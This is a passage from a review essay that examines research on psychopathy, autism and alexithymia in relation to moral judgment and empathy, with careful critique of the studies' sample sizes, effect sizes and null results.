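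The low-anxious psychopaths therefore resembled the vmPFC patients on personal dilemmas, as a theory based on missing emotion would predict. Their answers to impersonal dilemmas fit that theory less well, because the vmPFC patients had answered those normally. Something besides a weak emotional response, perhaps a general indifference to causing harm, probably also affected the psychopaths' answers.

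More recent work has not confirmed that psychopathic offenders are especially utilitarian. Dolan (2024), in *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths*, reports a Dutch experiment by Ronald Rijnders and colleagues with 24 psychopathic patients and 28 guards and nurses from the same hospitals. The patients accepted no more sacrifices than the staff did. When the victim would otherwise have survived and the harm required physical contact, the more impulsive patients were more likely to refuse. Rijnders suggests that they rejected such an upsetting act on impulse, which would mean they still found it upsetting.

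### Whether the question explains the conflict

*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. Sébastien Tassy and colleagues asked 102 French students both whether the sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. A student who scored ten points higher on a scale of callous and manipulative traits had about 1.5 times the odds of choosing the sacrifice, but only about 1.1 times the odds of judging it acceptable, and the difference in judgment was not reliable. Tassy's team proposed that psychopaths had answered normally in studies that asked for a judgment and abnormally in studies that asked what they would do.

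This explanation does not work for the Dutch experiments. Tassy and colleagues say that Cima's team asked whether the act was moral, but that team's paper gives the question as "Would you". Rijnders used the same wording and also found no difference between groups. The students' results are also only modest evidence that judgment and choice differ. The researchers analysed the two questions separately, and chance can produce a reliable effect on one and an unreliable effect on the other even if the true effects are similar. Nearly all the students were women, and none had been selected for a diagnosis of psychopathy.

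Even so, the distinction matters for the debate about emotion, because if psychopathy mainly changes what people say they would do, it affects motivation more than judgment.

### Accidents and fear

Researchers who still suspected a deficit argued that dilemmas were the wrong test for it. *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) instead used the stories about intentions and outcomes that had also been given to autistic adults and vmPFC patients. In one story about an accident, a woman gives her neighbour's child peanuts without knowing that he has a fatal allergy. Most people blame her a little because the child died, even though she meant well. The team predicted that psychopaths would blame her less because the death would affect them less.

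One study tested 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic prisoners in Wisconsin. The two groups had similar IQs. Each man read 48 stories and rated the act in each one from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible).

| | Psychopaths | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Failed attempt to harm | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| Harmless act | 6.17 | 6.02 |

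As predicted, the psychopaths differed from the other prisoners only in judging accidents more leniently. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance when the researchers compared the men (P = 0.05), but it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories, so it was not due to a few odd ones. Another 19 prisoners with intermediate PCL-R scores answered like the non-psychopaths. Across all the men, neither the interpersonal-affective factor nor the lifestyle-antisocial factor was separately related to leniency about accidents, so the study does not clearly show that the leniency came from a lack of feeling.

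It is also doubtful that the psychopaths judged the accidents badly, even though their answers were unusual. Many philosophers would say that someone who could not have known about the allergy did nothing wrong, and the psychopaths came closer to that view. Autistic adults had departed from the usual verdict in the opposite direction, by judging accidents more harshly.

Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, objected to standard dilemmas for a different reason. They argued that these dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. They expected psychopathy to affect judgments about causing other people distress. For example, one psychopathic sex offender told an interviewer that he knew his victims were frightened but did not really understand it, because he had been frightened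 himself and had not found it unpleasant.

Cardinale and Marsh therefore asked members of the public to judge acts that cause emotional distress separately from acts that cause physical harm, and found that psychopathic traits did then affect moral judgment. This supports a narrower version of Blair's theory, in which psychopaths have trouble with a particular kind of wrong and not with morality in general. The sex offender's remark suggests one reason for this trouble. Someone who doesn't find fear unpleasant may not think that threatening people does them much harm, so he could be mistaken about the victim's experience and not about whether harming people is wrong.

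### Which psychopathic traits matter

Two people with the same total psychopathy score can have different traits, and those traits might affect their answers to moral dilemmas in opposite ways. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, published in 2021, tested this with 60 male offenders in Germany, half of whom scored 25 or more on the PCL-R. The men answered personal dilemmas under three conditions, rating how acceptable each sacrifice was and how likely they would be to make it.

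In the first condition, participants only gave their answers. In the second, after each answer they saw a man's and a woman's face showing an emotion and guessed the victim's sex, so they saw the emotion without having to think about it. In the third, they said which emotion their choice would probably have caused in the victim. The researchers expected psychopaths to give fewer utilitarian answers when they had to think about the victim's feelings, because earlier experiments suggested that psychopaths can work out what others feel but often don't do so spontaneously.

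The four facets of psychopathy had different, partly opposing effects that depended on the condition. Such effects could cancel out in a total score, which might explain some of the null results elsewhere. But 60 men is a small sample for the many comparisons that four facets and three conditions allow. The emotional prompts also came after the men had answered each dilemma, so they could influence only the answers to later dilemmas.

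In 2022 Dillon Luke, Craig Neumann and Bertram Gawronski ran a larger, preregistered study, in which 443 people responded to the CNI model's dilemmas and completed a measure of the four facets of psychopathy. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, but their sensitivity to consequences and preference for inaction did not reliably differ from other people's.

Only the interpersonal and affective facets were independently linked to this weaker sensitivity to norms. The affective link fits the claim that emotion helps give moral rules their force. But the interpersonal facet covers traits such as grandiosity and manipulativeness, and a manipulative person may disregard rules for reasons that have little to do with a lack of emotion.

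### How large the difference is

In a meta-analysis of 23 published and unpublished studies with 4,376 participants, Marshall and colleagues found an average correlation of .16 between psychopathy and atypical answers to dilemmas, and .10 between psychopathy and atypical moral reasoning. They describe both correlations as statistically significant in the abstract, but in their detailed results only the one for dilemmas was reliably different from zero.

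A correlation of .16 means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in people's answers (.16 squared is .026). It corresponds to a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, someone picked at random from the more psychopathic group would give more utilitarian answers than someone from the other group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. An experiment as small as Cima's would usually miss a difference of this size.

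The correlation of .16 shows that psychopathic people are slightly more utilitarian, not that they judge slightly worse, because the researchers counted accepting the sacrifice in a dilemma as atypical. In tests based on Kohlberg's theory, they counted giving less weight to universal principles, such as human rights, or more weight to self-interest. A philosopher who defends utilitarianism would therefore score as atypical on the dilemmas, and so would anyone who agreed to pull the switch in the ordinary trolley case, even though most people would pull it.

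A theory based on missing emotion predicts the largest difference on personal dilemmas, but the meta-analysis did not find one there:

| Dilemmas analysed | Samples | Average correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 11 | .06 |
| Impersonal only | 7 | .09 |
| Both kinds combined | 7 | .26 |

Only the combined correlation was reliably above zero. It came largely from different studies, so it does not mean that combining the dilemmas revealed an effect that went undetected in each kind alone. Callous traits on their own were also not reliably related to dilemma answers (.13), although only four samples had measured them.

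The results varied widely, and about 85 percent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, so the true relation may be even weaker than .16, although this gap was not quite statistically significant. Only two of the dilemma samples, with 80 men in total, consisted of offenders assessed with the PCL-R. Most of the other participants were students and volunteers who had described their own personalities, so the meta-analysis is better evidence about mildly psychopathic people than about the men Blair tested.

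The evidence from adolescents is especially confusing. In the two adolescent samples in the meta-analysis, the more psychopathic participants gave *less* atypical answers (correlation −.22). Yet an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits have a wider range of moral abnormalities than adults do. It suggests that they may mature, or may just learn to present themselves better. Cima and colleagues note that in research on moral and conventional rules, psychopathic adults tended to forbid nearly everything and psychopathic juveniles to permit nearly everything, a difference that a single emotional deficit does not obviously explain.

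Marshall and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the small correlations is that psychopaths understand morality but do not care enough to act on it. They also consider whether the tests were too artificial, since people rarely face dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. Some evidence from more ordinary situations also suggests that psychopathy plays only a small role in moral judgment. In *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people in a brain scanner judged how wrong everyday misdeeds were. They rated harming someone else as much more wrong than harming oneself, and those with more psychopathic traits gave ratings similar to everyone else's.

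Neither result rules out Levy's view. Marshall and colleagues accept that psychopaths may give normal answers because they have learned what society expects, and quote a remark from 1962 that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music". According to the constitutive claim, someone who has only learned which answers are expected has not made a moral judgment, even if the answers are normal. But defenders of that claim can no longer cite psychopaths' failure on moral tests as evidence, as Prinz did, because most of the later studies found no general failure.

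## Whether psychopaths lack feeling and autistic people lack understanding, 2005 to 2026

Psychopaths' fairly ordinary moral judgments are evidence that moral judgment doesn't need emotion only if the psychopaths lacked the relevant emotion. Researchers usually assume that psychopaths lack affective but not cognitive empathy, and that autistic people lack cognitive but not affective empathy. So far, the evidence supports the assumption about autistic people better than the one about psychopaths.

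### Blair's proposal and the best direct test

Blair (2005), in *Responding to the emotions of others*, argued that empathy is a loose collection of partly separate systems. Besides cognitive and emotional empathy, he included motor empathy, the tendency to copy another person's expressions and movements. According to Michels's summary of the paper, Blair thought psychopaths had trouble only with emotional empathy, mainly in response to fearful and sad faces. He thought autistic people had trouble with cognitive and motor empathy, but said nobody knew whether their emotional empathy was normal.

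Blair had therefore not yet claimed a full double dissociation, which would require autistic people's emotional empathy to be intact. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, tested all parts of the dissociation together in 96 English schoolboys aged 9 to 16. Teachers had rated 21 of the boys as both badly behaved and callous, a combination the researchers called psychopathic tendencies. Another 23 behaved badly but were not especially callous, 21 had a diagnosis of autism, and 31 served as a comparison group.

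To measure feeling, the researchers asked each boy to imagine attacking another boy, either in retaliation or to get something, and to say how much he would care if the victim felt bad. They also asked how much fear or guilt he would feel in situations such as having made a quiet girl cry. The stories stated what the other child felt, so an autistic boy could not miss it the way a child could in the toy-hammer experiment.

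Two other tasks measured understanding. In a picture story, a boy hides some shared chocolate in his bag while a girl is out of sight. Participants said where she would think the chocolate was. They then learned that she had been watching through the window, and said where the boy would expect her to look. In the second task, they described cartoons of two moving triangles, one of which might be trying to trick the other.

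| Average score | Psychopathic tendencies | Autism | Conduct problems only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fear (1 to 4) | 2.28 | 3.09 | 2.54 | 2.90 |
| Expected guilt (1 to 4) | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Chocolate story (out of 14) | 14.0 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| Triangles: describing intentions (out of 20) | 12.3 | 11.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 |

When the imagined attack was a way to get something, the boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about the victim's feelings than the comparison boys did. They also expected to feel less fear, but the difference in guilt was not reliable. Conduct problems alone cannot explain these answers, because the boys who had only conduct problems answered much like the comparison boys. The autistic boys cared about victims as much as the comparison boys did but scored worse on both tests of understanding.

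A double dissociation predicts this pattern, but some of the evidence is weak. The researchers selected the boys in the first group partly for callousness, so the boys' lack of concern for victims mostly confirms that they and their teachers agreed about how callous they were. These boys also all got full marks on the chocolate story, which was too easy to reveal a difference between them and the comparison group.

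On the triangles task, the callous boys did not differ reliably from either the comparison boys or the autistic boys, though their average was closer to the autistic boys'. They scored about 0.6 standard deviations below the comparison group, a gap that an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect. The results therefore don't establish that boys with psychopathic tendencies understand other people normally.

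The two conditions can also occur together. *Autism spectrum disorder and psychopathy* (2006), by Rogers, Viding and colleagues, examined 28 autistic boys with difficult and aggressive behaviour. According to Jones and colleagues, those who also had psychopathic tendencies had trouble with both feeling and understanding, while the others had trouble only with understanding. This supports the idea that the two kinds of trouble are separate, but it also means autistic people do not always have normal affective empathy.

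### How well psychopaths understand other people

Jones and colleagues cited three earlier studies in which psychopathic adults were as good as other people at working out what someone thinks or feels, but none included more than 28 psychopaths. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse (correlation −.126). The correlation was similar for tasks about thoughts and intentions (−.15) and tasks about emotions (−.12).

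Psychopathic traits account for less than 2 percent of the variation in these scores, so the deficit is small. The deficit in schizophrenia is much larger, with correlations of around .5. In samples from prisons and hospitals alone, the correlation with psychopathic traits was −.11, which was not reliably different from zero or from the correlation in community samples.

Song and colleagues also calculated that a study would need about 388 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of this size. The median study had a 22 percent chance. The three early studies would therefore probably have missed a small deficit, so it is more accurate to say that psychopaths understand others nearly as well as other people do than to say that their understanding is intact.

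### Whether psychopaths feel less

Findings about psychopaths' emotions may conflict because researchers measure psychopathy with interview-based clinical ratings in prisons and questionnaires elsewhere. In *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025) tested this using studies that had applied both methods to the same people. They found only eight such studies, which provided 131 results. Psychopathy was essentially unrelated to performance on the emotional tasks, with an average correlation of −.03 for clinical ratings and .03 for questionnaires.

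So the choice of measure does not seem to explain the conflict, at least in these eight studies. But the tasks included naming facial expressions, gambling, holding back a response and learning to fear a signal. A person could do all of these normally and still be unmoved by someone else's suffering. Eisenbarth and colleagues themselves call the wider evidence of emotional impairment in psychopathy "dramatic and substantial", but accept that the link may be less robust than most theories suggest.

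Rosenberg Larsen and three colleagues looked at empathy more directly in *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), a systematic review of 66 studies, with 5,711 participants, that assessed psychopathy with a version of the Psychopathy Checklist. The studies used empathy questionnaires and tasks, or tested how well people recognised emotions. Of 1,672 results, 1,490 (89.1 percent) were not statistically significant. The reviewers conclude that there is little evidence that people with high psychopathy scores lack empathy.

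The reviewers counted results instead of averaging them because more than a third of the studies reported incomplete statistics, according to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* They estimated that averaging would have required them to omit or guess roughly half of the results. They also point to a conflict between the checklist and the tests, since a rater who gives someone a high score has usually judged that he lacks empathy. Either the raters are often wrong, or the tests miss what they notice.

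Rosenberg Larsen reached a similar conclusion about psychopaths' moral judgment in a 2020 review with Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths. In an article about his book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Rosenberg Larsen (2025) goes further, saying that research has never corroborated the common claims about psychopaths, including that they reliably lack empathy.

### What counting null results can show

A study can get a null result even when a difference exists. If psychopathy reduced empathy by as much as it reduces scores on Song's tasks, and 100 studies each had a 22 percent chance of detecting the reduction, about 78 of them would get null results. The 66 studies in Rosenberg Larsen's review averaged only 87 participants, so most of the null results he counted could have occurred even if psychopathy reduces empathy slightly.

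If psychopathy had no effect, about 5 percent of the results, or 84 of the 1,672, would still be significant by chance. The reviewers found 182, more than twice as many. The extra results could come from a real but small deficit or, as the reviewers suspect, from researchers who tried several analyses and reported those that gave significant results.

Sample size helps to distinguish these explanations, because studies with more power to detect a real effect should have fewer null results. In this review, the high-powered studies had slightly more null results than the low-powered ones (89.3 percent against 81.5 percent), which supports the reviewers' suspicion. But some of the null results in the count are not evidence against Blair's theory. For example, the theory predicts that psychopaths will have trouble recognising fear and sadness, but not happiness, so a normal score on happy faces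 is consistent with it.

Brain scans raise the same problem. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths, Koenigs, Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 imaging studies. Of 1,573 tests for a link between psychopathy and the structure or activity of three frontal regions, including the vmPFC, 85.4 percent were null.

Null results were less common in the larger studies of vmPFC activity (82 percent) than in the smaller ones (94 percent), as one would expect if some of the effects were real. But the significant results went in both directions. Overall psychopathy was associated with significantly less vmPFC activity in 15 of 222 tests and significantly more in seven. A consistent deficit would have produced significant results almost entirely in one direction.

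This makes it risky to treat psychopathy as an inborn version of vmPFC damage, as some theories do, or to combine evidence from the two groups as if they had the same impairment. It does not show that psychopaths feel as much as other people. Their emotions could differ because of other brain areas, or in ways that these scans were too imprecise to detect.

### The case for an emotional deficit

Some of the best evidence for a deficit appeared after Rosenberg Larsen's review. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, gave 804 prisoners the PCL-R and an empathy questionnaire. That is about nine times the average sample size in the review. On the questionnaire, the men reported how much they felt for people in misfortune (empathic concern) and how often they tried to see things from someone else's point of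 view.

Men who scored higher on the interpersonal-affective factor reported less concern, but not less perspective taking. Once the researchers allowed for the overlap between concern and perspective taking, the lifestyle-antisocial factor was linked only to less perspective taking. The 178 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R reported less concern and less perspective taking than the 289 who scored 20 or less. The difference in perspective taking disappeared when the researchers adjusted for concern, but the difference in concern remained when they adjusted for perspective taking.

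This supports a specific emotional deficit, and the men had no obvious reason to understate their sympathy. But the interpersonal-affective factor includes lack of empathy, and a man who tells the PCL-R interviewer that he doesn't care about his victims may well say the same on a questionnaire. Radecki and colleagues also point out that what people say about their empathy may not match their test results.

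Two meta-analyses from 2022 linked psychopathy mainly to reduced affective empathy and concern rather than reduced cognitive empathy. Studies of the general public have mostly found the same pattern. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, Utanğaç and Lander (2026) showed 227 adults photographs of people in emotional situations. Participants with more psychopathic traits said they empathized less with the people in the pictures, but they were about as good as the others at choosing the right word for the emotion.

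In *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*, Petrova (2026) describes Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards's survey of 300 adults. Callous people reported less affective empathy and concern, while people inclined to break rules and act aggressively reported less cognitive empathy. Answers about empathy accounted for 58 percent of the variation in callousness, perhaps partly because the two questionnaires contained similar questions.

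Studies of pain rely less on what people say about their sympathy. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026) describes a review that linked psychopathic traits to a higher tolerance for pain and a weaker brain response to other people's pain. People who are less bothered by their own pain may not fully appreciate how much they hurt others.

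### Empathizing when told to

Psychopaths may be able to empathize but seldom do so without being prompted. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned psychopathic offenders and other men while they watched films of one person's hand touching another's, sometimes affectionately and sometimes painfully. When the men simply watched, brain regions associated with empathy responded less in the psychopaths. When the researchers told everyone to empathize, the psychopaths' responses became about as strong as the other men's.

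If this is right, Cleckley's comparison with colour blindness is misleading, because a colour-blind man cannot see red by trying harder. It would also help explain why laboratory tests often miss a deficit that raters notice, since asking about someone's feelings prompts participants to consider those feelings. But similar brain activity does not prove that the men felt anything similar, because they may have imagined the touch vividly without caring about the person.

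Jean Decety and colleagues got a less favourable result in the same year. They showed 121 prisoners pictures of painful injuries, such as a finger caught in a door, and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. The most psychopathic men responded fairly typically when they imagined their own pain but not when they imagined another person's, so instructions to empathize may not always work.

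### What autistic people feel

The evidence on autistic people's affective empathy is more consistent. Besides their own results, Jones and colleagues cite studies in which autistic people found other people's distress unpleasant, and one in which autistic adults scored low on taking others' perspectives but not on feeling for them. Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism*, which summarizes a systematic review, describes autistic people's affective empathy as often intact or heightened.

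Some autistic people do respond less to others' emotions, and alexithymia may explain much of this. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone they liked received painful stimulation. People with more severe alexithymia had weaker responses in the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. Autism made no further difference once the researchers took alexithymia into account.

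About half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about one in twenty non-autistic people, according to a 2019 meta-analysis by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues. A researcher who compares the two groups without measuring alexithymia can therefore easily mistake its effects for those of autism. The questions may add to the confusion, because someone who cannot name what she feels may give a low rating when asked how sad an injury made her.

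In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood, Bird and colleagues studied alexithymia, psychopathic traits and autistic traits in adults from the general public. They linked psychopathic traits to trouble resonating with others' emotions and autistic traits to trouble taking others' perspectives. Jones and colleagues had found a similar pattern in boys with more serious difficulties.

### The double empathy problem

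The claim that autistic people lack understanding is only partly true. The autistic boys in Jones's experiment averaged 13.2 out of 14 on the chocolate story, and the autistic adults who judged accidents harshly had passed a false belief task. The difficulty also depends on who is trying to understand whom. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they experience the world and communicate differently. He called this the double empathy problem.

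For example, an autistic woman might look away from a colleague to concentrate on what he is saying. He thinks she is bored, and she doesn't realise that she has offended him. A psychologist who tests only the woman will record her mistake but not his.

In 2016 Rosanna Edey and colleagues tested the proposal with triangles like those in Jones's experiment. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles to represent actions such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising the intended action when an autistic adult had moved the triangles than when a non-autistic adult had. Autistic people may therefore score low on ordinary triangle cartoons partly because the cartoons usually show how non-autistic people would represent an intention.

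Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a broader version of the idea in 2020 by having 72 adults pass a story from person to person in chains of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. When the team repeated the experiment with 311 people in 2025, all three kinds of chain preserved about the same amount of detail. Both experiments are evidence against a general inability of autistic people to communicate, but the larger one did not support the prediction that mixed groups communicate worse.

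Milton's proposal also explains the results of some tests better than others. The autistic boys did slightly worse on the story about where the girl thinks the chocolate is, even though answering correctly doesn't require interpreting an unfamiliar expression or gesture. Many autistic people probably find it harder to work out what others think, and mutual misunderstanding makes the difficulty look larger and more one-sided than it is.

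### How much of the dissociation holds up

The double dissociation is better supported for autism than for psychopathy. Autistic people often have some trouble working out what others think or feel, and there is fairly good evidence that most of those without alexithymia respond emotionally once they know. This supports the objection to Kennett that conscientious autistic people may be acting on ordinary concern for others.

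The claim about psychopaths is weaker than the claim about autistic people. Psychopaths understand other people nearly as well as anyone, and those with strong interpersonal-affective traits probably feel less concern for them. But the evidence for reduced concern relies heavily on self-report, and laboratory tests of offenders have not consistently confirmed it. So when a psychopath judges a moral dilemma as most people do, this is not a clear example of judgment without empathy.

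The small differences that Marshall and colleagues found in psychopaths' moral judgments are consistent with a partial loss of concern. To find out whether this loss causes the differences, researchers would have to measure both in the same offenders and check whether the men who feel least for victims also judge unusually.

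## Alexithymia as the explanation of unusual verdicts, 2014 to 2026

Some autistic people respond weakly to other people's emotions, and much of this seems to come from alexithymia rather than autism. In 2013 Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook extended this idea to other emotional difficulties that researchers often attribute to autism. If their alexithymia hypothesis is right, and if emotion affects moral judgment, alexithymia may also explain why autistic people sometimes give unusual moral verdicts.

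The hypothesis could help explain why experiments have produced conflicting results. In 2013 Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and colleagues found that autistic adults were more willing than other people to sacrifice someone in a personal dilemma. However, *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* mentions an unpublished study that found no such tendency. The autistic volunteers in one study may have included more people with alexithymia than those in the other.

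### The Toronto scale

Nearly all this research uses the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire with 20 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Seven statements, such as "When I am upset, I don't know if I am sad, frightened, or angry", are about difficulty identifying feelings. Five are about difficulty describing feelings, and eight are about a habit of attending to outside events instead of feelings. Totals run from 20 to 100. People who score 61 or more count as alexithymic, and those who score 52 to 60 as possibly alexithymic. Estimates of the share of autistic people who have alexithymia range from 40 to 65 percent.

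Measuring alexithymia by self-report is odd because it asks people to recognise their own difficulty in knowing what they feel. To agree that they can't tell sadness from anger, respondents have to notice that they are upset, try to name the feeling and realise that they have failed. Someone who always mistakes anxiety for a stomach complaint may never realise this and so may score low, while someone who examines her feelings closely and finds them hard to put into words may score high.

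### Alexithymia and the footbridge

For *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, Patil and Silani recruited 331 Italian speakers online, mostly young adults. They completed the Toronto scale and an empathy questionnaire, and rated from 1 to 7 how morally appropriate two sacrifices were. The average rating was 2.51 for pushing the man off the footbridge and 4.56 for diverting toxic fumes from a hospital room with several patients to a room with one.

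As Patil and Silani had predicted, people with more alexithymia considered the push more appropriate. Someone who scored 20 points higher on the Toronto scale had about 1.6 times the odds of giving a higher rating. But the correlation was only .14, so alexithymia accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in ratings. In the fumes dilemma, the relation was about a third weaker and just missed statistical significance. But the margins of error for the two dilemmas overlapped widely, so the experiment doesn't show that alexithymia matters only when the harm is personal.

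Patil and Silani attribute the result to a lack of empathic concern. People with more alexithymia reported less concern (correlation −.125), and people with less concern approved more of the push (−.119). The product of these two correlations is about .015, roughly a tenth of the .14 correlation between alexithymia and approval, so lower concern can explain only a small part of that link. Patil and Silani concede that their sample was too small to detect correlations of this size reliably.

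### A relation only in people without autism

*The impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and alexithymia on judgments* (Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) compared 25 autistic adults with 22 non-autistic adults who had similar scores on the Toronto Alexithymia Scale. Everyone read 100 statements, such as "I could easily hurt you" and "I bought you a present", and rated how acceptable it would be to say each one to someone. They also chose which of five emotions each statement made them feel.

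The two groups gave similar ratings on average. Among the non-autistic adults, those with more alexithymia gave much more unusual ratings (correlation .72). They thought it more acceptable to frighten or anger someone, and less acceptable to make someone happy. The autistic adults showed no such relation (−.05). This counts against the simple form of the alexithymia hypothesis, that alexithymia affects judgment in the same way in autistic and non-autistic people.

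Brewer and colleagues suggest that the autistic adults did not base their judgments on emotion and may have relied on learned social rules instead. In support of this, non-autistic adults who chose unusual emotions also tended to give unusual acceptability ratings (.74), but autistic adults did not (.09).

Patil and his co-authors replied that the autistic adults' alexithymia scores may have varied too little for an effect to appear. The scores did vary less, with a standard deviation of 10.3 compared with 16.0, but by the usual correction for a narrower range, this would have reduced a correlation of .72 only to about .55.

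Another reason for caution is that few non-autistic people have alexithymia, so a comparison group with scores like those of autistic people is bound to be unusual. The task also tested manners as much as morality, since saying "I never wash my hands" is unpleasant for the listener but wrongs nobody.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

In *Divergent roles*, Patil, Giorgia Silani and two colleagues tested 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults in Vienna on six personal dilemmas, six impersonal dilemmas and six practical problems. The autistic adults said they would make the sacrifice in 13 percent of the personal dilemmas, compared with 25 percent for the non-autistic adults. In the impersonal dilemmas, the figures were 58 and 55 percent.

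Neither difference was reliable, and *Divergent roles* calls the autistic adults' verdicts normal. But the experiment was too small to show that the groups were alike. On personal dilemmas, the results were compatible with anything from 27 percentage points fewer sacrifices in the autistic group to 3.5 points more.

Seven of the 15 autistic adults scored above the cut-off for alexithymia on a German version of the scale, and none of the non-autistic participants did. If alexithymia makes people more utilitarian, the autistic group should have accepted more sacrifices. The researchers proposed that other autistic traits had the opposite effect. Autistic people often find tense social situations overwhelming, and someone who feels overwhelmed when she imagines pushing a man may refuse in order to escape that feeling.

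An invented example shows how the two effects could cancel out. Suppose a person with neither trait accepts four sacrifices out of ten. Each point of autistic traits reduces that number by one, and each point of alexithymia raises it by one. Four autistic people might then answer like this:

| | Autistic traits | Alexithymia | Sacrifices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 2 | 3 | 5 |
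| Emma | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Frank | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The four people accept four sacrifices on average, the same as people with neither trait, so a comparison of group averages would show no difference. Analyzing one trait at a time would show little more. People with more autistic traits usually have more alexithymia too, so each extra point of autistic traits goes with only 0.2 fewer sacrifices. Only an analysis that includes both traits shows their full effects, which are one fewer sacrifice for each point of autistic traits and one more for each point of alexithymia. Statisticians call this suppression, because each trait hides the effect of the other.

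The Vienna data have this pattern. In *Supplementary data for "Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits"*, Patil, Melsbach and colleagues report, in standard deviations, how strongly each trait predicted the autistic adults' willingness to make personal sacrifices, after adjustment for age, gender and depression.

| | Without the other trait in the analysis | With both traits in the analysis |
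|---|---|---|
| Autistic traits | −0.13 | −0.70 |
| Alexithymia | 0.41 | 0.84 |

Only the figures in the last column were statistically significant.

Such estimates need large samples because they depend on the few people whose two traits differ. In the invented example, all the evidence for the opposite effects comes from David and Emma. If Emma misread one dilemma and accepted four sacrifices instead of three, both estimated effects would fall by half.

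The Vienna analysis used 15 people, too few to reliably detect a small effect of alexithymia. If the true effect is as small as the correlation of .14 among the Italian participants, a study would need about 400 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, assuming the two traits were unrelated. It would need about 700 if the traits correlated at about .65, as the Vienna figures imply they did after the adjustments.

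The researchers also fitted a more detailed model, with 11 effects, to data from the same 15 people. In that model, autistic traits predicted more personal distress, and distress predicted fewer sacrifices. But the link from alexithymia to lower empathic concern, which the explanation requires, was not reliable.

Another problem is that cancellation can explain almost any result. The researchers did not predict whether autistic adults would accept more or fewer personal sacrifices, because they thought the answer depended on the mix of traits in each sample. The proposal is testable only if researchers measure both traits and predict the direction of each effect in advance.

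### Larger samples

Ng, Ong and Gawronski (2024), in *Empathy, Trait Autism and Alexithymia, and Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, studied 964 people. Those with more autistic traits gave more weight to utilitarian considerations and no less weight to moral rules. The researchers did not find the effect of autistic traits that the Vienna study had reported. Alexithymia predicted moral judgments even after they controlled for cognitive and affective empathy, so lower empathy probably does not fully explain its effect. However, the study measured autistic traits rather than diagnosed autism.

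Studies of diagnosed adults are still small. In *Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability*, 30 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults mostly made the same decisions in six dilemmas, both immediately and after 20 seconds of reflection, but the two groups rated the acceptability of the acts differently. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* cites another study in which autistic people made different decisions from non-autistic people in life-or-death dilemmas, so the evidence on group differences still conflicts.

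The link between alexithymia and utilitarian answers has better support. For *Effects of Alexithymia on Moral Decision-Making in Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), researchers at Hunan Normal University in China asked 1,261 students whether the sacrifices in seven dilemmas were acceptable. Students with more alexithymia accepted more of the sacrifices (a standardised effect of .27), in both personal and impersonal dilemmas. Difficulty identifying feelings was the best predictor of the answers, and difficulty describing feelings did not reliably predict them independently.

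In a second experiment, the researchers used the CNI model with 1,355 other students, split at the median Toronto score. The high scorers were less sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences and no readier to act in general. People with psychopathic traits are also less sensitive to norms, but in some studies they were slightly less sensitive to consequences and readier to act too. The two groups of students differed very little in ordinary sacrifices. On average, high scorers were willing to make 2.93 out of six and low scorers 2.78.

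The researchers conclude that alexithymia blunts the emotional reaction to breaking moral rules. But they measured neither emotion nor empathy, and they describe the second experiment as exploratory, so a preregistered replication would be valuable.

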